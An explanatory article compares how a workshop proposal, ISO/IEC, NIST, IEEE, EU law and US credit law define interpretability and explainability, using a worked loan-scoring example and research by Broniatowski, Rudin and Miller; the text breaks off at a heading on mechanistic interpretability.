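# Interpretability of algorithms, defined as what stakeholders can understand about a system

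## What the definition says

Interpretability is how well people can understand the computer systems that make or inform decisions, such as who gets a loan or which patient a doctor should see first. Stanford HAI's *What is Interpretability?* gives the common definition, which is how well people can follow the way an AI system reaches a decision or prediction. Under a fuller definition, an algorithm is interpretable when stakeholders can understand its objective, why it behaves as it does and whether it serves its purpose, and they reach this understanding in time to use it.

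The fuller definition comes from a workshop at the Alan Turing Institute in London on 11 January 2023. The AI Standards Hub's announcement, *Towards transparent and explainable AI*, described it as a chance to help shape two documents then in early draft at ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations. According to the Hub's *Event review*, 21 people from companies, government, civil society and universities took part. Their text, which appears in the Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability*, defines interpretability as the "ease with which a stakeholder can comprehend in a timely manner" a system's objective, the reasons for its behaviour, whether it is working as its purpose and stakeholders' expectations require, and how different inputs could lead to different outcomes. The text is a proposal to a committee and does not have the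 status of a standard. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reproduces ISO's definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body".

### Algorithms, models and systems

An algorithm is a set of rules that a machine follows to turn an input into an output. Programmers write many algorithms by hand. In machine learning, they instead write a learning algorithm, which adjusts a set of numbers until the results fit a set of examples, such as past loans with a record of who repaid. This produces a trained model, which PHG Foundation's *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) describes as the output of a learning algorithm applied to training data. Someone who complains that "the algorithm" refused them a loan usually means the trained model or the whole system around it.

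OECD's *What is AI?* treats a model as a core component of an AI system. At a lender, the rest of the system might include the application form, the database that supplies the applicant's debts, the cut-off for approval and the letter sent at the end. The workshop put its definition under the label "algorithms", although the wording refers to an AI system. When a reader questioned the labels on the AI Standards Hub forum, Adam Leon Smith, one of the two standards experts who guided the workshop, replied that "AI system" seemed a good change. That term fits better because a formula has no purpose until somebody uses it.

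A small invented lender makes all of this concrete. It scores each applicant with one line of arithmetic:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + months of credit history

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the lender approves anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 6 months of credit history scores 60 − 36 + 6 = 30, so the lender refuses the loan. The inputs are the applicant's three figures, and the outputs are the score and the refusal. The lender fitted the weights 2, −3 and 1 to the records of earlier borrowers so that the score would predict missed payments in the first year. But the lender wants to make five-year loans that borrowers repay in full.

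The lender has a second version of the model, an ensemble of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions (is debt above 10? is income below 35?) that ends in an answer. Each tree gives an answer for an applicant, and the system takes the majority. The ensemble mostly makes the same decisions as the formula, but no one can read it as a whole. A patient person could trace any single tree and still not know why the majority of the 500 gave the answer they did.

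People call such a model a black box, a phrase that covers two different problems. PHG Foundation's report quotes a definition in which the internal workings are either "unknown to the observer or known but uninterpretable to humans". ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) uses a separate term for each problem. An outsider can obtain only the outputs of a closed box, while an opaque box does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form, whoever has access to it. The loan formula on a locked server is a closed box to the applicant, even though a schoolchild could calculate it. The ensemble on an auditor's own laptop is open but still opaque. Publishing the code would therefore help people understand the formula but do very little for the ensemble.

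### Who understands, and what

The definition concerns what stakeholders can understand. ISO/IEC use "stakeholder" for any individual, group or organisation that can affect a decision, be affected by it, or perceive itself to be affected. In the loan example, this includes regulators, earlier borrowers whose records were used to fit the model, and a neighbour who wrongly believes the lender has a file on them. An applicant, a loan officer and an auditor are enough to show how the definition works.

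A stakeholder must first understand the system's objective, meaning what its makers built or trained it to achieve. The loan score's objective is to predict missed payments in the first year. A reader can see from the formula's three weights that debt counts against an applicant, but the same weights could belong to a score for fraud or profit, so somebody has to tell the reader what the lender fitted them to. In some other systems the objective is implicit in the training data, and the OECD points out that the human engineer may then not know what it is.

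The definition also covers the reasons for the system's behaviour. In ISO/IEC's draft vocabulary, behaviour is any observable effect of the decision process, from one decision to a statistical property of all of them. The refusal is one example, and the applicant's score explains it. Income added 60 points, debt subtracted 36, and six months of credit history added only 6. A pattern across many applicants also counts as behaviour. Someone with the same income and debt but three years of credit history scores 60, so the lender will refuse people who have only recently begun to borrow far more often than people with similar finances and a longer record. A person might fully understand the single refusal without noticing this pattern.

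The remaining item is whether the system serves its purpose, which is what the people who deploy it want it to do in the world. A loan score could predict first-year payments perfectly and still be a poor guide to five-year loans, because a borrower can pay on time for twelve months and default in the third year. Stakeholders need repayment records to find out whether this happens, since the formula doesn't contain that information. A bad loan score is still interpretable if everyone can see its failings, because the definition requires that stakeholders be able to tell whether the system works, even if it doesn't.

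### In time, as expected, and for other inputs

The workshop did not specify how many hours or days "in a timely manner" allows. A single limit would hardly work, because the deadline depends on what the person has to do next. An applicant needs the reason for a refusal before the period for complaints ends or the seller of the house finds another buyer. The loan officer needs it while the applicant is still at the desk. An auditor may have months, though the lender decides more loans using the same score each month.

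One of the notes to the definition says that a stakeholder may need training to comprehend the information, which is slightly at odds with the word "ease". A month's course is reasonable for an auditor who will use it for years, but a system that takes a month to learn is not interpretable in any useful sense to an applicant who has two weeks to respond to a single refusal.

The definition includes expectations because a system can serve its owner's purpose and still surprise other people. A lender's scoring formula might work well for the lender but have no term for a steady job, which a loan applicant may expect to count. An applicant who understands the system will know that the job made no difference and can object to the rule instead of sending in more payslips.

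Strictly read, the clause about inputs is one more thing to understand, but it is most useful as a test of whether someone understands the reasons. A person who knows only that "debt was too high" cannot say what would have been low enough. With the formula, they can calculate in a few seconds that a debt of 8 instead of 12 gives 60 − 24 + 6 = 42, enough for the lender to approve. With the ensemble, the practical way to find out is to submit an altered application and see the result, which may not hold for the next applicant.

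### The applicant, the loan officer and the auditor

Suppose the lender uses the formula and prints it, with the cut-off, on every refusal letter. The applicant can redo the sum, see that the score fell 10 points short, and work out what would close the gap. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar loan scenario, in which the applicant may want to know how to get a better risk score and the lender may worry that applicants who understand the system will game it. If the lender also states in the letter what the score predicts and what it wants from its loans, the applicant knows the objective and the purpose. The applicant still can't tell whether the score serves that purpose, because the evidence is in other people's repayment histories. To meet the definition in full, the lender would have to publish some result, such as the share of approved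 borrowers who repaid over five years, in terms the applicant can follow.

The loan officer has to explain the refusal on the spot and notice when a case has gone wrong. If a clerk has entered the debt twice, as 24, the score drops to −6, and an officer who understands the formula will see that this makes no sense for the customer. The officer should also know that the score predicts only the first year, or an approval may sound like a promise that the customer can afford all five years. Loan officers may well not know this. Tomsett and colleagues observe that the employee who deals with customers may simply pass on a decision whose logic was settled by more senior employees.

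An auditor cares less about any one applicant than about which records the lender used, what it fitted the score to predict, whether people who score above 40 actually repay over five years, and who is harmed by its errors. With the lender's files, the auditor can answer these questions and may find, for example, that many approved borrowers pay for a year and then stop. The applicant and the officer could not have found that out from the formula alone.

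If the lender switches to the 500 trees, the auditor loses little. The documentation still states the training target, and the auditor can still compare decisions with repayment records without reading a tree. The auditor can also run thousands of invented applications through the system to map where approval turns into refusal. The applicant loses nearly everything, because a letter with 500 flowcharts attached would be complete but useless. The officer may know from experience that high debt usually ends in refusal, but won't understand why the ensemble departs from that pattern in some cases.

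Even a very simple model can be uninterpretable to some stakeholders. If the lender gives the formula to its staff but hides it from customers, the officer understands the refusal but the applicant does not.

### A relation between a system and a person

The definition makes interpretability a relation between a system and a person rather than a feature of code, so we can't say whether a loan score is interpretable without specifying to whom. Tomsett and colleagues similarly define interpretability as the degree to which an agent gains, and can use, the information a system provides.

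*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives the relation a mathematical form. Write *m* for the model, *h* for the user's own reasoning and τ for a translation from the model's terms into the user's. For an application *x*, there are two ways to reach a conclusion in the user's terms. One is to run the model and translate its result. The other is to translate the application and let the user reason from there. The model is completely interpretable to that user if both give the same answer for every possible *x*:

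τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*))

An applicant who has the formula and can multiply reaches "refused" both ways. Because *h* appears in the equation, the verdict on the same model can differ between users. The paper treats interpretability as a spectrum, which agrees with the workshop's word "ease", and states that a naive check of the equation is intractable. The equation covers only part of the workshop's definition, because it describes what the model does with an input but not whether five-year loans are repaid.

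*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) sets three conditions for a model to be interpretable to a user of limited capacity. Each concept must mean the same thing to the user as it does in the model, the concepts must together determine the output, and the model must combine them only in ways the user can handle. The ensemble fails the third condition for almost everyone. The formula can fail the first. If 4 thousand of the applicant's 12 thousand in debt is a car loan that the applicant doesn't think of as debt, the applicant will compute 42, expect approval and not understand the refusal.

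The person's aim also matters. In its account of interpreter-relative explanation, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that someone who wants to make a crude intervention may be content with a different level of detail from someone who wants performance guarantees. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) urges researchers to state their intended audience and the decisions they hope to support.

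"Interpretability" has other established uses, and much of the technical literature follows them. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats it as primarily a feature of the model's form. In that sense, the formula is highly interpretable and the ensemble is much less so, regardless of who is examining them. The same paper counts mechanistic interpretability, the analysis of a model's computations in terms of basic processes, algorithms or circuits, as a major aspect of its definition. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds no universal consensus on exact definitions and notes that many authors use "interpretability" interchangeably with "explainability", a related term for the ability to account for a system's behaviour.

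A commenter on the AI Standards Hub forum argued for a stricter definition than the workshop's, under which a model is interpretable if experts in the subject can predict its output for each input with relative ease. Smith doubted that this would hold in all cases. The loan example partly supports this doubt. An applicant can work out by hand every decision the formula will produce, and may still not know that the lender fitted it to the first year of a five-year loan.

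## How standards and laws define interpretability and explainability

The workshop's definition of interpretability covers a system's objective, the reasons for its behaviour and its fitness for purpose. Some standards bodies put most of this under explainability or transparency, and the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and US credit law do not define interpretability. Comparing what each text requires somebody to understand is therefore more useful than comparing the terms they use.

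### ISO and IEC use explainability as the umbrella word

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), provides the vocabulary for the two organisations' other AI standards. It defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. A note adds that the explanation answers "why?" without arguing that the system took the best course. Under this definition, the refused loan applicant from the earlier example should learn that income, debt and credit history produced the score, but the lender need not show that refusing the loan was wise.

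The vocabulary has no entry for interpretability. ISO/IEC also leave it out of their list of topics under trustworthiness, which includes explainability and transparency. They do define predictability, as the property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about a system's output, which is close to the workshop's clause about different inputs. For example, a system is predictable to an applicant who can work out that paying off 4,000 euros of debt would lead to approval.

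In September 2025, ISO/IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification with both "explainability" and "interpretability" in its title. ISO uses technical specifications where a full international standard would be premature. In the introduction, ISO/IEC criticize "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and choose explainability as the umbrella term. They hope to help people comply with legal requirements "labelled one way or another".

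In TS 6254, a system is explainable if "a given human audience" can understand why it behaves as it does. That phrase substantially changes the older definition in 22989, under which a lender could argue that its explanation of the 500 decision trees is understandable to humans because a statistician can follow it. TS 6254 requires the lender to name the audience first, and if the audience is the applicant, the statistician's understanding is irrelevant. This definition is very close to the workshop's idea of interpretability, except that ISO and IEC treat explainability as a property of the system and limit it to the reasons for the system's behavior.

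A public ISO/IEC draft from March 2025 contains thirty definitions, but none of them defines "interpretability" on its own or uses the workshop's wording. The nearest entries are "interpretation" and "intrinsic interpretability". The draft treats an explanation as something somebody expresses and an interpretation as the understanding a person reaches, either by hearing an explanation or by looking at the system. For example, an applicant who reads the loan formula and sees the minus sign in front of debt has made an interpretation without an explanation. Both explanations and interpretations concern a rationale, meaning the grounds a system actually used, or a justification, meaning grounds that would have been sufficient.

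Intrinsic interpretability, by contrast, is a property of the model, and an opaque box such as the ensemble of trees lacks it. According to a note, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intrinsically interpretable. The final edition keeps the draft's definition of explainability word for word, along with a note that explainability methods include ways of enabling interpretations as well as producing explanations. So for ISO and IEC, making a model that people can read directly is one way to achieve explainability.

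The draft covers the rest of the workshop's definition under other headings. It lists design goals and performance as examples of information that a transparent system's makers might communicate to stakeholders. Expectations appear under trustworthiness, which ISO/IEC define as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. A lender could satisfy the transparency entry by sending every applicant a page of statistics on five-year repayment, even if no applicant understood it, because transparency in this vocabulary concerns communication and only explainability requires comprehension.

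### NIST puts "why" under interpretability

In January 2023, the US agency NIST issued *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for organisations that manage risks from AI. It treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics. Transparency can show someone what happened in a system, explainability can show them how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show them why it did so and what the decision means to them.

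In the loan example, the "what" is that the applicant scored 30, below the cut-off of 40, and the system refused the loan. The "how" is the arithmetic, 60 − 36 + 6. The "why" is harder to separate from the arithmetic. The lender might answer that, in its records, people with this much debt and this short a credit history have often missed payments in their first year. That answer gives the score a meaning beyond the sum and shows what the lender trained the score to predict.

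NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms" underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the "meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". It drew this distinction from its earlier psychological work on how people make sense of numbers.

Two widely used vocabularies therefore conflict. ISO and IEC place the reasons for a system's behaviour, the "why", under explainability, while NIST places them under interpretability. Suppose the lender buys its ensemble of trees under a contract that demands an "explainable" system. A supplier following NIST's framework could deliver a diagram of how the 500 trees vote and consider the job done, but a lender following TS 6254 would still expect the reasons for the system's behaviour.

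In practice, the conflict between definitions matters most when someone uses one of the terms outside its framework. NIST lists "explainable and interpretable" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI, so an organisation that follows the whole framework has to address both. NIST's advice, which is sensible whichever definitions an organisation uses, is to describe how the system functions in a way suited to the user's role, knowledge and skill, and to tell people why it made a particular prediction.

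NIST (2023) treats whether a system serves its purpose separately, under the heading "valid and reliable". It uses an ISO definition of validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. For the lender, that evidence would be five years of repayment records. A loan score could be interpretable in NIST's sense and still fail validation. NIST also warns that organisations may have to trade interpretability against predictive accuracy or privacy, and it leaves the choice to people who know the setting.

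The framework also covers users' expectations, though mostly as something for the organisation to study. NIST wants a system's intended purposes, the types of users and their expectations to be "understood and documented" before anyone decides whether to deploy it. At the lender, this understanding belongs to the staff. They might record that an applicant expected a steady job to count and still send that applicant a letter that never mentions jobs.

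On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which in most writing about AI means a system far more capable than any human. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to adopt a second, broader sense that can include even a modest credit model, and NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* is updating its communications to match. The published 2023 definitions remain the reference point while the successor is a draft, and anyone who quotes NIST on interpretability should give the version.

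### IEEE, the EU expert group and the aviation regulator

The engineers' association IEEE made transparency the main term in IEEE 7001, its 2021 standard for autonomous systems. The standard defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and presented in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. Explainability is the extent to which a stakeholder can readily interpret and understand the information. IEEE's definition of transparency is much more demanding than ISO's because a true but unreadable document would not meet it.

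IEEE 7001 is also unusual because it turns its definitions into graded requirements. These run from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5 and differ between groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training. At level 3, the user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, the user can also ask what the system would do in a different situation. For example, a loan officer could enter a debt of 8 instead of 12 and see that the system would approve the loan it had refused. Level 4 covers the workshop's clause on different inputs more directly than any ISO or NIST definition does.

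The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel from industry, universities and civil society, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The group treated explainability as part of transparency and defined it as the ability to explain both a system's technical processes and the related human decisions. Explaining the human decisions matters for the lender because analyzing the formula cannot explain why managers set the cut-off at 40.

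One passage of the guidelines comes closer to the workshop's definition than anything in ISO's vocabulary or NIST's framework. It states that when a system significantly affects people's lives, they should be able to demand a suitable explanation of its decision process. The explanation should be timely and suit the expertise of the stakeholder, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. People should also be able to find out how far the system shapes the organisation's decisions, what design choices its makers took and why the organisation deployed it. The passage therefore covers the audience, the reasons, the purpose, the time limit and part of the objective. The guidelines cover evidence that the system works separately, in advice to communicate its accuracy and limitations. The guidelines, which have no legal force, also acknowledge that it is not always possible to explain why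 a model produced a particular output, and they suggest traceability and audits for such cases.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, gives a shorter definition in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. It defines explainability as the capability to give a human understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with the appropriate level of detail and the appropriate timing. An explanation of a warning that reaches the pilot only after landing would not meet this definition for use in flight, although it might suit an investigator. EASA distinguishes explanations for people who operate a system from those for people who develop it or examine it afterwards. The definition does not cover the system's objective or whether the system serves its purpose, which aviation certification handles through other requirements.

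None of these texts includes all the workshop's clauses in a single definition. The 2019 guidelines contain most of them, but across several passages and under the term "explainability."

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 13 concerns what the organisation using a system, which the Act calls the deployer, should understand about it, and Article 86 concerns what a person affected by its use should understand.

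Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, must supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, and known circumstances that could create risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Because of the words "where applicable", a provider of the 500 trees could give thorough figures on accuracy but very little information on why a particular person was refused.

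Annex IV of the Act requires the provider's technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimise for. The applicant would need this information to learn that the score concerns only first-year payments, but the documentation is meant for regulators and assessors, and the Act gives the applicant no way to read it.

Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. The deployer must have based the decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A loan applicant has this right even if a loan officer signed the refusal, since the article covers decisions that a human takes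 with the help of a system. The right applies only as far as other EU law does not already provide it.

In the 2024 version, Articles 13 and 86 were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed on a new date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its August 2026 date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk credit systems to apply to until December 2027.

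### The GDPR and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Under Article 15, people such as loan applicants can ask an organisation what personal data it holds on them and why. If the organisation makes decisions about them by automated means alone, with legal or similarly significant effects, they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. For years lawyers disagreed over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

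The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments. CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted, partly by invoking trade secrets.

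The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. The company had to give this explanation in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges reasoned that people who cannot understand a decision cannot effectively exercise their GDPR right to contest it.

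The court also suggested that a company could tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. For example, the lender could tell the loan applicant, "With a debt of 8,000 euros instead of 12,000, you would have scored 42 and we would have approved the loan." The lender can produce such a sentence for either version of its model. The court's suggestion is quite close to the workshop's clause about different inputs, though the court apparently reached it separately.

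The Court ruled that trade secrecy does not automatically justify withholding information. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An official may therefore understand the lender's whole formula while the applicant sees only part of it.

The ruling does not fully meet the workshop's definition. Article 15 entitles the applicant to know the purposes for which the lender processes their data, but "to assess creditworthiness" would probably be a sufficient answer, and it leaves out the difference between a first-year score and a five-year loan. The article does not require the lender to show that the score works. The lender normally has one month to respond, which may be too late for an applicant who wants to buy a house.

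### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning to score applicants. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The lender generally has 30 days to give notice of its decision. A statement that the applicant failed to reach the required score, such as "you scored 30 and needed 40", is insufficient even if it is true.

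Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender's reasons for denying credit must relate to factors it actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter has to mention it. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. One accepted way to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant with people whose scores only just passed.

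Suppose the borrowers who scored just above the lender's cut-off averaged 56 points for income, −33 for debt and 18 for credit history, for a total of 41. The refused applicant scored 60, −36 and 6 on the same factors.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 56 | +4 |
| Debt | −36 | −33 | −3 |
| Credit history | 6 | 18 | −12 |
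| Total | 30 | 41 | −11 |

The letter would therefore put credit history first, although debt took by far the most points off the applicant's score. Both rankings accurately describe the same refusal. The commentary also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants, which could produce a third ranking. An applicant who receives the letter cannot tell which comparison the lender made.

The lender also does not have to state how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of credit history" as a reason without saying whether the history was too short or how long it needed to be. So American law requires lenders to give their true reasons, but not reasons the applicant can act on. The EU Court's suggestion of describing a change that would have altered the result would be more useful to someone who plans to apply again.

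The lender and its supervisors judge whether a credit model serves its purpose. OCC (2026), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for examiners of US national banks, has six pillars. The first is a clearly defined and documented purpose, and the second concerns the consequences if a system's output is unfit for that purpose. The framework covers credit decisions but is aimed mainly at generative AI and at agents, which can act on their own. The agency's separate principles for model risk apply to conventional models such as the loan formula. In either case, the applicant sees a short list of reasons rather than the evidence, available to the bank and its examiner, on whether the model serves its purpose.

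### Coverage of the definition, text by text

Every text covers the reasons for a system's behaviour in some form. Fewer cover its objective or the evidence about its purpose, and those that do often direct this information to a regulator or the deploying organisation instead of the person the decision affects.

| Text | Objective | Reasons for behaviour | Different inputs | Whether it serves its purpose | Time |
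|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, 22989 and TS 6254 | Design goals, under transparency | Yes, under explainability | Partly, under predictability | Performance, under transparency; expectations, under trustworthiness | Not in the definitions |
| NIST, framework 1.0 | Partly, through the meaning of the output | "Why" under interpretability, "how" under explainability | Not in the definitions | Separately, under validity | Not in the definitions |
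| IEEE 7001 | Not in the definitions | Yes, under transparency and explainability | Yes, for users at level 4 | Not in the definitions | Immediate answers for users from level 3 |
| EU ethics guidelines | Partly, through design choices | Yes, under explainability | No | Partly, through accuracy and limitations | "Timely" |
| EASA | No | Yes, under explainability | No | Not under explainability | "Appropriate timing" |
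| AI Act, Article 13 | In technical documentation under Annex IV | Where applicable, for deployers | No | Intended purpose and accuracy, for deployers | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Main elements of the decision, for affected people | No | No | No fixed limit |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Not expressly | Yes, as the logic involved | Suggested by the Court in 2025 | Purposes of processing, without evidence of success | Normally one month |
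| US credit law | No | Principal reasons | No | Not for applicants | Generally 30 days |

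## The difference between interpretability and explainability

Researchers disagree about the two words as much as the standards bodies do. Mittelstadt warns in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no broadly agreed boundary between them. Some writers use them to distinguish a system's purpose from its mechanism. Others use them to distinguish a model that people can read from an account produced afterwards, and many see no difference. The subject of mechanistic interpretability, a large research field, is closer to what NIST calls explainability.

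### Purpose against mechanism

The psychology behind NIST's wording comes from the agency's April 2021 report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021). In it, Broniatowski argues that interpretation and explanation are different mental processes. People interpret an output when they work out what it means for a decision, given the system's purpose and their own goals and values. They explain it when they describe the process that produced it, often so that somebody can repair or improve the system. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic.

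The distinction rests on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and decision-making. The theory holds that people form several mental representations of information at once. A verbatim representation keeps the exact detail, such as "5 to 10 per cent", while a gist keeps the meaning in a simple form, such as "almost certainly not". People do not derive the gist from the verbatim representation, and they prefer to decide with the least precise representation that still distinguishes their options. They try "some or none" first, then "more or less", and use exact figures only if neither is enough to decide.

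A gist depends on what the person already knows, so it is more than a rounded number. Broniatowski gives the example of programs that classify online accounts as malicious or harmless, where half the accounts are of each type. One program is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would prefer the program with the higher figure. An expert would see that 52.4% is hardly better than a coin toss, and that swapping the other program's two labels would make it right 73.3% of the time.

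The report's medical example is a system that advises doctors on antibiotics for upper respiratory infections. For one patient, it estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a bacterial illness and recommends no antibiotics. An explanation only shows the calculation, in which the model's weights for fever, cough and other symptoms are multiplied by the patient's values and added up. From an interpretation, the doctor learns that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could cause unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. The doctor can weigh those points against information missing from the model, such as this patient's unusual susceptibility to infection.

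The case of a refused rental applicant is closer to the loan example. The explanation gives the model's coefficients, the applicant's values and a result below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant looks risky because they have no rental history, so the remedy is to establish one. Broniatowski allows that someone asked to explain the refusal might answer that people without a rental history have no experience of paying rent on time. That counts as a causal explanation, but the applicant learns much the same from it as from the interpretation, so the boundary between the two is already blurred here.

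A diagram in the report suggests why the boundary between interpretation and explanation moves. It arranges a loan system in five levels: recommending loans, determining a credit score, running a neural network, computation, and the physical machine. A person learns how the system does something by moving down a level, and why by moving up. The credit score is both how the lender reaches its recommendation and why it runs the network. If so, interpretation and explanation are two directions of inquiry, and whether a statement is one or the other depends on the level where the questioner started. Broniatowski concedes that the dichotomy is "not absolute", since a developer may see the meaning in the coefficients immediately. For people without a developer's training, a more interpretable system may be less explainable.

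### Readable models and accounts made afterwards

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes interpretable models from explainable machine learning. Developers usually limit an interpretable model's form so that it is useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject. They might allow only a few inputs, or require that more debt never raises a credit score. Explainable machine learning, in Rudin's sense, starts with a black box and adds another model that imitates it.

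Rudin thinks people should stop using imitations to explain black boxes when the stakes are high. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an imitation that matched the black box in every respect would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. Suppose the lender fits a simple formula to the decisions of its 500 trees, and the two agree on 900 of 1,000 applications. The other 100 applicants would receive letters describing a calculation that gives the opposite of the decision they received.

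An imitation can also reproduce a system's decisions but misdescribe how the system makes them. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model can imitate COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS itself uses only the other two. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

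Rudin recommends using readable models from the start. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The lender is in a similar position, since its formula mostly makes the same decisions as its trees. In Rudin's view, it should make its decisions with the formula instead of using the formula to imitate the trees.

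The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. It holds for an explanation that replicates a whole model, but most people who ask for an explanation want something smaller. Mittelstadt separates a model's functionality, meaning its internal calculations, from its behaviour, meaning its outputs, and notes that one can explain an output without knowing every relationship inside the model. If the lender reruns the trees with a debt of 8 instead of 12 and they approve the loan, the sentence "with a debt of 8,000 euros we would have approved" is true. Mittelstadt also finds it confusing to call an approximation model an explanation, and would treat it as a tool for deriving explanatory statements. Rudin's argument is strong against a lender that copies the tool's output into the letter without checking it.

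Broniatowski objects that a simple model is readable mainly to people with the right training. In one well-known case, a readable model of pneumonia risk assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Its readers could see this, but they needed medical knowledge to explain it. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A nurse who read the model correctly and used it to decide who could wait would have put those patients in danger. Still, experts were able to notice the problem because the model was readable, which counts in Rudin's favour.

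### Writers who treat the words as synonyms

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2017) writes, "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'." In the survey, both terms mean the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. The observer can reach that understanding through an explanation, or because the decision is easy to understand without one.

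Miller does not separate "interpretability" from "explainability", but keeps the distinctions that other writers use the two words to make. For Miller, a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how the system made it. Miller also reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Physics explains why planets are spherical, whereas the answer for ball bearings can be that their designers wanted them that way. This is almost the same as Broniatowski's contrast between mechanism and purpose, except that Miller uses "explanation" for both.

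Many people who work with AI also use the words interchangeably. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 experts in industry and universities about systems that process text. Seven said the terms were interchangeable. When the researchers asked for definitions, ten said interpretability concerned the model's inner workings, and ten said explainability concerned its outputs, regardless of how the model worked inside. That is roughly the reverse of NIST's usage. The sample is too small to show how common each usage is.

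A 2026 paper on rating the reliability of news sites, *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, also follows the experts' usage. It defines interpretability as how well a human can understand a model's internal mechanics, and explainability as the ability to give a reason for an output after the fact. It presents its system's justifications as insights into each decision but states that it does not evaluate their quality. Under this definition of explainability, a system can count as explainable even if no one has checked whether its reasons are good.

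In *GFGE*, a framework for generating explanations, Zhong (2026) describes two other positions in the wider literature. Some writers hold that a transparent model can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that an interpretable model may fail to give a valid explanation. Because some writers also treat the two terms as synonyms, the sentence "this model is interpretable" conveys little until the reader knows which view the writer holds.

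### The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability"

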